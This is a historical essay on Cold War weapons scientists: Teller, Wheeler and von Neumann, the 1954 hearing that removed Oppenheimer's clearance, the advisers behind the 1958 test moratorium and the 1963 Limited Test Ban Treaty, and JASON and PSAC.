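Teller became more firmly opposed to a test ban. At an earlier meeting on disarmament he had said he was unhappy with any agreement that began with the word "don't". In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Teller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that ratifying it would be a grave mistake. He argued that the country needed tests in the atmosphere to develop a defence against missiles, and to learn whether its own missiles and radars would keep working during a nuclear attack. He also thought the Soviet Union had learned more about these effects than the United States had, through the large series of tests with which it ended the testing moratorium in 1961.

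Teller was right that underground tests could not reproduce explosions high in the atmosphere. But the treaty did not stop weapons development, since the United States carried out more tests after it than before. How much the lost knowledge mattered for missile defence depended on whether a defence could work against an enemy who could simply build more missiles, and many other weapons scientists thought Teller was far too optimistic about that. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

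### Wheeler and von Neumann

Two other advocates had secure posts outside the laboratories, so their cases help to separate conviction from the influence of an institution. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, told Aaserud (*John Wheeler*, 1988) that he had been slow to see the danger from Hitler. As late as 1939 he thought that Europe would find peace only if it united, and that Germany was bound to unite it. He later called this a very big misjudgment. During the war he helped design the plutonium reactors at Hanford. His brother died fighting in Italy in October 1944, and Wheeler came to believe that an earlier bomb might have saved him.

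Even so, Wheeler went back to Princeton in 1945 and did not agree to Teller's requests to work on the hydrogen bomb until after the Soviet test of 1949. He then left research he loved and set up a Princeton group to do calculations for Mike. When the work was done, he returned to physics and became a leading authority on gravitation. He also went on advising the government and campaigned for a new defence laboratory. Since he stayed away for four years and returned after the Soviet test, Wheeler looks more like someone persuaded by events than someone kept in weapons work by an institution.

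John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was more hawkish than Teller. He too came from Budapest, and he told senators in 1955 that he had violently opposed Marxism since living under it for some months in 1919. Around 1950 he favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. He later led the committee that urged the Air Force to speed up work on long-range missiles, and he joined the AEC in 1955. The government knew his views when it gave him these posts, so selection explains his rise better than absorption does. Neither his employer nor Teller's depended on hydrogen bombs, so their arguments are harder to dismiss as a defence of their jobs.

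### Was Teller absorbed?

Teller does not fit the absorption account well, because his original reason for doing the work persisted. He had told Szilard in July 1945 that the problems interested him, and Germany's defeat did not change that. He was warning of a new enemy seven years before Livermore opened. The laboratory was founded partly because of him, and according to its own history, his influence on its choice of programmes remained especially strong.

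Some of the evidence for Teller's motives is weaker because he revised his past. Wellerstein notes that in later life Teller sometimes argued that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, though his letter to Szilard had favoured combat use. The historian Robert Crease describes this as a version of history that Teller may have wanted to be true. In his memoirs, Teller also took back his statement in the letter that the work was terrible. His later explanations therefore need support from documents of the time. Such support exists for his early distrust of the Soviet Union, which appears in his letters from the end of 1945.

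Livermore may still have made Teller less willing to compromise. He welcomed international control in 1946 but opposed even a partial test ban in 1963, after five years as first the laboratory's director and then one of its leading figures. He kept recommending tests over the years, but his reasons changed from winning the race to cleaner bombs to missile defence. However, the Soviet bomb, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 could have hardened his views even if he had never worked at Livermore.

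His colleagues' positions in 1963 suggest that a laboratory's interests did not determine its scientists' views. John Foster, Livermore's director at the time, had technical objections to the treaty. Bradbury supported it, though Los Alamos had as much to lose as Livermore. York and Harold Brown, both former directors of Livermore who had moved to the Defense Department, also supported it. York's views had begun to change much earlier. Teller complained that within two weeks of starting work in Washington in 1958, York had "changed his mind about what the laboratory should be attempting to do".

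## The 1954 hearing that removed Oppenheimer's clearance

Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in June 1953. He told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online chronology that quotes many original documents. That December the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. After a four-week hearing in the spring of 1954, the commission voted not to restore it.

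### What the clearance allowed

Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 and was now only a consultant the AEC rarely used. But Eugene Zuckert, one of the commissioners who voted against him, explained in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) that Oppenheimer still had access to a great deal of sensitive information. Los Alamos sent him detailed reports on its weapons, and other agencies relied on his AEC clearance when they wanted his advice. Zuckert doubted that more than a handful of people in the government had ever had as much of this information at one time.

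An adviser who loses his clearance also loses much of his public authority. Oppenheimer had explained why in a July 1953 *Foreign Affairs* essay against excessive secrecy. He wrote that no responsible person would "hazard an opinion" on a subject if he believed that others knew the truth and he did not. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could still criticize nuclear policy, but any official could reply that he no longer knew the facts.

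### Why his past became a charge

In the late 1930s and early 1940s, Oppenheimer gave money to left-wing causes through the Communist Party. His brother, his wife and a former fiancée had all been party members. The FBI opened a file on him in March 1941, and the Army's security officers knew about his past while he ran Los Alamos.

In November 1946, shortly before handing the programme over to the AEC, Groves described the wartime policy on such people in a letter to David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman. He wrote that he had cleared some individuals despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty", mostly because the project needed their knowledge, and that he now saw no reason why the AEC could not remove them. Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of them on long after Hiroshima, so he could not have thought them very dangerous. Wellerstein,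 who published the letter, thinks Groves was protecting himself. Groves testified in 1954 that he had wanted to force Lilienthal to act. Groves apparently did not have Oppenheimer in mind, and the AEC cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. But Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy and by 1954 the AEC's general manager, used the same reasoning about Oppenheimer, writing that he had been essential during the war but that his value had since declined, according to a concurring opinion published by the Atomic Energy Commission (1954).

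The rules had also become stricter. In April 1953 Eisenhower ordered agencies to suspend anyone whose employment might not be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". A loyal employee could fail this test, because any serious doubt counted against them.

### The charges

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the chief aide of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. An AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". The FBI thought the letter distorted many of the facts, but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. The White House also feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would accuse it of protecting Oppenheimer. On December 3 Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

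On December 21 Strauss and Nichols showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and raised the possibility of his resigning. They gave him less than a day to decide. He consulted two former AEC lawyers in an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request. He refused to resign. In his formal reply, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (Oppenheimer, 1954), he wrote that he could not accept "the suggestion that I am unfit for public service".

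Most of the charges in Famous Trials' *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer (December 23, 1953)* concerned his life before 1943. Nichols listed organizations Oppenheimer had joined, reported payments to the Communist Party of $150 a month until April 1942, and Communists he had known or hired. The most damaging charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that a chemical engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he did not report the approach until August 1943. He then invented a story about three approaches instead of one and withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it in December.

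The last charge concerned the hydrogen bomb. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the weapon on moral, technical and political grounds, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, tried to turn senior Los Alamos staff against it, and slowed its development. Three months later, Eisenhower told reporters that there had been no delay. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted Nichols's letter, asked to leave the case in February 1954 and resigned from the agency after its decision.

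### An unequal hearing

The case went to a board of three: Gordon Gray, a university president; Thomas Morgan, an industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. Strauss had chosen them himself, largely because he thought they would rule against Oppenheimer, and he hired a trial lawyer, Roger Robb, to present the AEC's case. Robb spent the week before the hearing going through the files with the board, without Oppenheimer's lawyers present. The board then heard forty witnesses between April 12 and May 6. It later reported that it had read about as many pages of files as of testimony. Oppenheimer never saw the FBI reports in those files.

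The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and listened to his conversations with his lawyers. The historian Priscilla McMillan, whom the chronology quotes, counts at least 273 wiretap reports that an FBI official carried to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. The reports showed them what Oppenheimer's side was planning. Some people at the FBI were uneasy, according to Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb. One agent wrote on April 9 that the taps had produced "absolutely no information of security interest". The Bureau kept them going because Strauss found them "most helpful".

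Robb received his clearance in eight days, but Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, still had none when the hearing ended. This was partly because Garrison had decided in February not to apply and changed his mind only in late March. Strauss then told Nichols not to give him an emergency clearance or delay the hearing for him. The bigger problem was that the AEC refused to show Garrison documents that Robb could then have declassified on the spot and use to question witnesses. Oppenheimer therefore had to explain papers and conversations up to eleven years old without preparation, and he looked dishonest if he misremembered.

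Some of his answers would have hurt him at a fair hearing too. He admitted under oath that he had lied to an Army security officer about an espionage attempt. Garrison later guessed, in a letter Herken quotes, that Oppenheimer had wanted to keep Chevalier out of it but "was a bad liar and he got confused".

### The students he had named

Oppenheimer had helped investigators for years, sometimes in ways that harmed his former students. In the summer of 1943 he told Army officers that two of them, Rossi Lomanitz and Joseph Weinberg, were Communists, and that Lomanitz had revealed information about the project. In 1949 he testified about another, Bernard Peters, in a closed session of the House Un-American Activities Committee. A newspaper in Rochester, where Peters taught, printed a summary of the testimony. Peters, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf protested, and Oppenheimer wrote to the paper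 to limit the damage.

This cooperation did not protect him. The Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion (1954) listed his letter about Peters as a defect of character because it contradicted his testimony. It also cited his support for Lomanitz's return to the project in October 1943, after he had reported him, and his 1950 denial that he had known in the 1940s that Weinberg was a Communist. The government had compared what he said about his students with his earlier statements to officials, so each time he informed on someone, he added to the record that Robb could use against him.

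### Rabi and Teller

Isidor Rabi thought the AEC did not need a hearing. He testified that Oppenheimer gave advice only when asked, so officials who did not want it could stop asking. He listed what Oppenheimer had given the country, including the atomic bomb, and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?"

Edward Teller testified that he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal. But he found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and said he would "feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands". Gray asked him whether granting clearance would endanger the country. Teller said he saw no reason to deny clearance on grounds of intent, but if the question was one of "wisdom and judgment", he thought it wiser not to grant it.

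Teller later said that he had meant to support Oppenheimer until, just before he testified, Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's own secret testimony. In *Testifying and the repercussions*, an undated interview, Teller regretted not telling the board about this. His answer at the hearing, however, concerned Oppenheimer's judgment since 1945, and Robb did not need to show him anything about that, because Teller and Oppenheimer had disagreed about the hydrogen bomb for years.

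In *Edward Teller on "Loyalty" (1948)*, Wellerstein (2012) doubts that Teller's testimony changed the result. It fills 18 of the transcript's 992 pages, and Wellerstein thinks the most damaging witness was Oppenheimer himself, whose testimony fills about 230. He also prints a 1948 letter in which Teller, who was considering a return to Los Alamos, worried about loyalty investigations. Teller did not want to have to avoid a person "merely because he is a convinced communist", and described two such friends without naming them. Norris Bradbury assured him that this would be no obstacle, but suggested that he might give the FBI their names.

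### Two votes

On May 27 the board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, with Evans dissenting. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets. Gray and Morgan objected to his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and his lack of candour at the hearing. They accepted that he had not openly opposed the bomb after Truman's decision, but thought the work would have gone faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. Garrison asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later measure his enthusiasm for an official programme.

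Strauss was still unsure of his fellow commissioners. Gray had promised witnesses more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in publishing their testimony, but on June 14 the commissioners voted four to one to release it. Green later wrote that a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that publication would ruin his image, and that Strauss hoped publication would win over the doubtful commissioners. The Federation of American Scientists newsletter reported that two members of the Joint Committee had complained that if the record was to be public, the hearing should have been too.

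On June 29 the AEC voted four to one against Oppenheimer. The majority cited "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and his continuing association with Communists, including a visit to Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. They denied that either the AEC or Gray's board had given weight to his opinions in the 1949 hydrogen bomb debate. That is hard to believe of the board, whose majority had written that his conduct in the matter affected the country's security, whatever his motives.

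Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, dissented. He argued that a security risk is someone likely to reveal secrets, and that after years of surveillance nobody had shown that Oppenheimer had ever revealed one (Smyth 1954). He called the lies about Chevalier inexcusable but pointed out that they were eleven years old. The majority had a reasonable answer to part of this, since an official who lies to investigators about espionage can do harm without revealing any secrets. The AEC may also have learned something new from the hearing. According to Herken's notes, Nichols recalled that Groves had given his security files to the FBI in 1946, so the commissioners who cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 had not seen everything. Those files justified a careful review, but not the way Strauss ran it.

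Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to expire on June 30, the day after the vote. In March Garrison had proposed that the AEC restore his clearance and let the contract run out without consulting him, but Strauss and Nichols refused. Zuckert explained that letting the contract lapse would only postpone the problem, because other agencies would keep asking for Oppenheimer. Lee DuBridge, who had served with him on the General Advisory Committee and now chaired a White House science committee, had just written that Oppenheimer's advice would be "of critical importance" to its next study. Rabi's solution would have let the AEC ignore Oppenheimer, but denying him clearance also stopped DuBridge from consulting him on secret matters.

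### The hydrogen bomb and the Air Force

Robert Wilson, who had called the 1945 meeting at Los Alamos, recalled in his 1982 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Oppenheimer had first made enemies in the Air Force and that the dispute over the hydrogen bomb then made matters worse. He did not think the bomb was the main reason Oppenheimer lost his clearance.

Wilson had the order of events wrong. The advisers opposed a crash programme in October 1949, and Oppenheimer's quarrels with the Air Force came mostly from two later studies. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, which recommended small atomic weapons for the defence of Western Europe instead of relying entirely on large bombs. In the summer of 1952 he played a minor part in a study that favoured radar and air defence. Air Force leaders saw both studies as threats to their long-range bombers. Wilson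 took no part in secret work after the war and admitted that he was repeating what other physicists said at the time.

The documents give more weight to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols devoted a long charge to it and did not mention either study. But opposition to the bomb cannot have been enough by itself. Rabi had condemned it more strongly than Oppenheimer, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, and DuBridge kept his post too. Unlike them, Oppenheimer had a long security file and had lied to investigators. He also had a determined enemy in Strauss, whom he had humiliated before a congressional committee in 1949 over exports of radioactive isotopes. Oppenheimer still had influence, and early in 1953 a report from his disarmament panel calling for more candour about the arms race impressed Eisenhower and alarmed Strauss. The policy disputes gave Oppenheimer's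 opponents a motive to remove him, and they could use his past as legal grounds.

### What other scientists did

Many physicists were furious, but few acted on it. Wilson remembered colleagues making threats and expected some of them to resign as government advisers. As far as he knew, none did, and others took over Oppenheimer's role almost at once. Rabi and DuBridge, who had both wanted to keep him, went on advising the government, so the hearing did not drive scientists out of government service. It is much harder to know whether it made them more careful in their advice. Wilson thought it had made honest advice dangerous, but he was not an adviser.

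Physicists punished some of those they held responsible. Many shunned Teller for years. When Eisenhower nominated Strauss as Secretary of Commerce, Wilson and others lobbied against him through a group called the Last Straws Committee. The Senate rejected Strauss in 1959. Wilson was not sure the group had made any difference. He later felt ashamed of its part in the campaign, which he attributed partly to a desire for revenge.

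Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but he never regained his clearance. Wilson, who had quarrelled with him over his support for Cold War policy, found him disappointed but not broken, and closer to the man he had admired at Los Alamos.

In October 2014 the Department of Energy, the AEC's successor, released the full transcript in 19 volumes. Scholars found that the newly opened testimony tended to exonerate Oppenheimer, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. On December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death in 1967, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. In her public statement, she called the case "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" (Granholm, 2022). Her order did not decide whether Oppenheimer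 should have kept his clearance.

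## Advisers who stayed inside and the test ban of 1963

Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe testified for Oppenheimer in 1954. They kept their clearances and went on advising the government after he lost his. Within five years they had helped bring about a pause in nuclear testing, and the partial test ban treaty followed in 1963. This episode is the best argument for staying inside the weapons establishment to change its policy.

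### A committee that could reach the president

Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never asked it for advice. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, reports that its members nearly resigned together but stayed to see whether Eisenhower would make better use of them. He made little use of the committee for more than four years.

Eisenhower had been interested in halting nuclear tests since at least May 1954. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes him complaining that month that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his advice on nuclear weapons came mainly through Strauss, the AEC's chairman, who opposed any halt. When Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to the White House in June 1957 to promote "clean" bombs, Eisenhower had no weapons scientists of his own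 to check their claims.

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the committee, and Rabi, its chairman, urged him to appoint a science adviser. Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and moved the enlarged committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Robert Bacher, a physicist who served on it, had long thought that scientists needed direct access to policymakers. He told Aaserud (1986), in *Robert Bacher*, that he had seen many government agencies fail because they brought in technical people only three or four levels below the policymakers.

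The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that on October 29, with Strauss in the room, Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting Teller and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. He argued that the United States was ahead and that more testing would only help the Soviets catch up. Eisenhower answered that stopping tests now would be a "complete, sudden reversal". He wanted the rival scientists to meet and settle their differences, and asked whether they respected one another. Rabi said only that they had known each other for twenty years or more.

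Access to the president also gave PSAC some power to limit other people's access. In December 1958 Teller wanted to warn Eisenhower against a test ban. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records Teller's fear that White House staff would pass any letter to Killian and that the president might see only a "brief and disparaging version". Strauss thought Teller was probably right. Szilard had met a similar obstacle in 1945, when Groves held on to his petition. But the AEC and the Defense Department could still put the laboratories' case to Eisenhower directly, so the president now heard both sides.

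### Bethe's panel and the question of detection

In January 1958 Eisenhower ordered a study of whether anyone could police a test ban and what the United States would lose by accepting one. Bethe chaired the panel. Its members, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, included Harold Brown of Livermore, two scientists from Los Alamos, and representatives of the Air Force, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the AEC. Because their own people sat on the panel, the laboratories could not easily dismiss its findings.

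Underground tests were the main difficulty. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but distant instruments record a buried explosion mainly as a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. In the Office of the Historian's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the panel estimated that about 2,500 tremors above a certain size occurred in the Soviet Union and China each year, and that seismic stations could identify 88 percent of them as earthquakes. Inspectors might have to investigate the other 300. The panel proposed about 70 stations in the two countries, backed by mobile inspection teams and some flights over Soviet and Chinese territory. It expected this system to detect all tests except some small underground ones.

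The CIA's member thought far fewer stations would be enough, because the Soviets would not risk a series of secret tests if they had a good chance of being caught. Seismologists could estimate that chance, but how high it had to be was a political decision, and the negotiators argued about it for the next five years.

Bethe's panel could not agree on whether a ban would be a net military advantage, and it made no recommendation. PSAC then considered the question at a three-day meeting that April at an air base in Puerto Rico, according to part of its secret record that the human rights organization ICAAD has put online. All but one of the members favoured a ban, concluding that it would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained". This procedure was sounder than the Scientific Panel's in 1945, when its members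 rejected demonstrating the atomic bomb, although nobody had tried to design a demonstration. Bethe's panel had established the facts together with opponents of a ban, and a more independent group had then judged what followed from them.

Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, but in 1957 and 1958 he and Bethe argued inside the government that a halt to nuclear testing would preserve an American lead. This argument was more likely to persuade officials than a moral one, but it would work only as long as the lead lasted.

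### Fallout, Pauling and Pugwash

By then a large public movement wanted the tests to stop. A crewman on the Japanese fishing boat caught in the 1954 Bikini fallout had died, and people had learned that fallout was getting into milk and children's bones. The AEC denied that testing harmed anyone's health, but a 2001 government study, which Burr and Montford cite, tentatively linked the fallout of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths.

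The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957) lists two of the best-known protests against nuclear testing, Albert Schweitzer's appeal of April 23, 1957, and a petition that the chemist Linus Pauling released on June 3. About 2,000 American scientists had signed it by then, and Pauling went on to collect signatures abroad. More than 9,000 scientists had signed when he gave it to the United Nations in January 1958, and the total later passed 11,000. He lost the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology because of the campaign. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped him gather signatures, and he refused. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962.

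Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, chaired the 1955 press conference at which the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed days before his death. It called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, including three from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat ran until 1973, gave Soviet and Western scientists a place to talk unofficially. Jerome Wiesner, a PSAC member, attended the Moscow conference late in 1960, weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser.

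On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed a record of the argument this set off in Washington. At a meeting on April 26, Dulles, the Secretary of State, feared that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies unless it showed that it favoured reducing arms. He asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation". Strauss called testing a false issue. Killian replied that the country would keep its lead, that inspectors could police a halt, and that five more years of tests would bring only "marginal improvements".

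Dulles wanted a halt because of opinion abroad, and Killian could tell him that it would not endanger the country. Neither reason had been enough on its own. Protests had grown through the first half of 1957, but Eisenhower still listened to Teller and Lawrence, and Rabi failed to win him over that October. The outsiders made it politically harder to continue testing, and the advisers then made a military case for stopping.

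### Geneva, the moratorium and a mistaken estimate

The two sides agreed to let scientists study detection before diplomats negotiated. James Fisk of PSAC led the American delegation to the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva that July and August. The American Institute of Physics (1998) notes that the choice of delegates reflected the split among American physicists, with Lawrence representing the opponents of a ban. The Soviet and Western experts agreed that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

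On August 22, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. He had told Strauss two days earlier that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through some last tests and then stopped.

Those last American tests, code-named Hardtack II, included several underground. Air Force analysts concluded from them that earthquakes were much harder to tell from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. PSAC was honest enough to announce this on January 5, 1959, though it hurt the committee's own cause. The Soviet delegation in Geneva called it a diversion. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the Americans took several years to find the mistake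 because secrecy kept most of the seismologists who might have corrected it from checking the data.

Teller argued that a country could also hide a test by muffling the explosion. In 1959 Bethe had to explain to the Soviet delegation one way of doing this, which was to explode the bomb in a huge underground cavity. He later wrote that this had embarrassed him, because it implied that the Soviets would cheat on a massive scale. Still, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and suspend those temporarily. On May 1 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of agreeing on that treaty.

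The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off about fifty explosions in three months. Bethe led a panel that studied the results. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that he thought Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the moratorium. In January 1962 he said publicly that a test ban was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue" and that the United States should test the designs it needed. This was consistent with his 1958 case for a ban, which had rested on an American advantage. But he also thought neither side had much left to learn about nuclear weapons, which was a good reason to stop testing. Pauling, who objected to fallout and the arms race itself, had no reason to change his mind when the Soviets caught up.

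### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy wanted a ban partly because he feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to agree, but they still disagreed about how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans had lowered their demand from twenty to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

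Scientists at a Pugwash conference in September 1962 proposed sealed automatic seismic stations as a partial substitute for inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them, so Pugwash influenced the negotiations, but the stations did not settle the dispute over inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position".

In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations with its own instruments. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the AEC, had proposed much the same thing in January 1959 so that underground tests could continue while the two sides worked on verification. Teller, who fought the treaty in 1963, had himself suggested in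 1958 that a partial ban might allow underground tests. The advisers had recommended stopping all tests, but the treaty was close to the AEC's fallback position.

Kennedy still needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued in April that the country had to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. If they had testified against the treaty, the Senate would probably have rejected it. They supported it after he accepted four safeguards: an extensive programme of underground tests, modern laboratories with enough money to keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of foreign tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24.

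The United States carried out nine underground tests in the last months of 1961, more than forty in 1964, and more than 700 between the treaty and 1992. France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere. The treaty therefore reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. It spared a great many people from radiation, but it also removed the danger that had made ordinary voters care about testing. Diplomats did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has not entered into force.

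### Why the advisers did better than in 1949

Rabi had sat on the General Advisory Committee in 1949, when it failed to stop the hydrogen bomb. The committee reported to the AEC, and its views reached Truman through officials who disagreed with one another. In 1957 Rabi could speak directly to a president who was already looking for a way to stop testing. The public knew almost nothing of the hydrogen bomb debate until it was nearly over, but in the spring of 1958 Time reported on Bethe and Teller's opposing testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The advisers also asked for less than they had in 1949. Eisenhower could resume testing if the Soviets cheated, so a pause was less risky for him than giving up a weapon would have been for Truman. By April 1958 the Soviet government had already stopped its tests.

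The advisers had arranged very little of this. They had stayed on a committee that two presidents ignored for six years, and it gained influence only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which nobody could have counted on in 1951. But if they had resigned, Eisenhower would have had to look elsewhere for independent advice. Bethe's work on the hydrogen bomb also helped, because he knew what the laboratories could still gain from testing. Robert Wilson could not have chaired the panel, because he refused all work that required a clearance.

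Near the end of his life Eisenhower told Killian that his scientists had seemed to be in Washington "to help the country and not to help themselves". This was a little generous, because elite physicists used their influence to win government money for research as well as to promote arms control, as Bridger points out in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*.

### JASON and the end of the President's committee

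In 1958 John Wheeler helped organize Project 137, a summer study of defence problems. Some of its younger participants founded JASON in 1960, a group of mostly academic physicists who spend part of each summer on secret work for the government. In 1966 Freeman Dyson and three other members began a study of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They were alarmed by a well-connected official's remark that it might be useful to throw in a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing.

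*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, which the four finished in March 1967, argued almost entirely in military terms. The enemy moved in small groups through forest and offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon. Replacing the conventional bombing of North Vietnam would take about 3,000 such weapons a year. If the Soviet Union or China then supplied some to the enemy, crowded American bases and ports would be much better targets. The argument was strong, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision. When General William Westmoreland began looking into nuclear weapons for the defence of Khe Sanh in 1968, Washington told him to stop, and he later said this was because officials there feared the press.

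JASON's other work on Vietnam turned out worse. In the summer of 1966 its members and a group that included George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not working. They proposed blocking supply routes with a barrier of electronic sensors and mines, which several of them hoped would replace the bombing. The Defense Department built a version of the barrier but continued the bombing, and used the sensors to find targets in Laos. Kistiakowsky stopped advising the Pentagon in 1968. In 1982, close to death, he urged readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to "forget the channels" and organize a mass movement for peace.

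PSAC lost influence under Lyndon Johnson and came into open conflict with Richard Nixon. Rigden attributes the break to two programmes that Nixon strongly supported, a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner. Former PSAC members testified against the missile defence system in 1969, and it survived in the Senate by a single vote. That year Richard Garwin, who had turned the Teller-Ulam idea into the design for the Mike device, headed a White House review that recommended cancelling the airliner. Nixon kept the report secret and asked Congress for the money anyway. In 1970 Garwin, still a member of PSAC, told Congress that the airliner was a mistake. Congress cut off its funding the next year, and Nixon abolished PSAC early in 1973.

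## Whether absorption, conviction or selection explains who stayed

Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the bomb when his reason for doing so no longer applied, while Edward Teller's reason continued to apply. Many of the other scientists in this history lost at least part of their original reason for the work but continued, in the laboratories or as advisers.

| Who | Reason for joining | What changed | Channel used | Result | Personal cost |
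|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | To deter a German bomb | He heard in 1944 that there was none | Resignation, in silence | No visible effect | Lost papers; no entry to the United States until 1964 |
| Franck and Szilard | Fear of a German bomb | Germany surrendered | Report and petition to officials | The attack went ahead | Army surveillance of Szilard |
| Campaigners of 1945–46 | Mixed | They could speak in public | Congress and the press | Civilian but not international control | Suspicion of disloyalty |
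| Oppenheimer | Mixed, including curiosity | A workable hydrogen bomb design in 1951 | Official committees | Truman rejected his 1949 advice | His clearance |
| Bethe | Fear of a German bomb | The Korean War, then the 1951 design | Public appeal, then work inside | Hydrogen bomb; test moratorium of 1958 | Little |
| Teller | Interest in the problems | He saw a new enemy in 1945 | Lobbying the military and Congress | A second weapons laboratory | Many physicists shunned him |
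| Rabi | To win the war, as a consultant | Eisenhower wanted a halt to tests | The president's science committee | Test moratorium of 1958 | None on record |

The reasons for joining are less certain than a table makes them look. *Always the target*, an article from the American research institute IEER, states that the émigré physicists joined "for one overarching reason", to get the bomb before Germany did. But Teller, also an émigré, gave a different reason in his letter to Szilard.

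Four explanations could account for why people stayed. The institutions may have changed the scientists' views. Real events, such as the war with Japan, the Soviet test and the Korean War, may have persuaded them. Those who disagreed may have left, so that mostly believers remained. Or many may have gone on disagreeing without an effective way to act on it. None of these explanations fits everyone. Pressure of work helps explain why so few people at Los Alamos reconsidered in 1945, events best explain Bethe's return in 1950, and selection probably explains much of the agreement inside the postwar laboratories. The lack of an effective way to act is a much better explanation of why dissenters failed than of why they stayed.

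### Pressure of work at Los Alamos

If working at a laboratory changes scientists' views, those views should come to differ from the views of outsiders who know the same facts. Los Alamos and the Met Lab in Chicago allow a rough comparison. Scientists at both knew by May 1945 that Germany had lost. Some of the Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report and signed a petition, while hardly anyone at Los Alamos objected openly.

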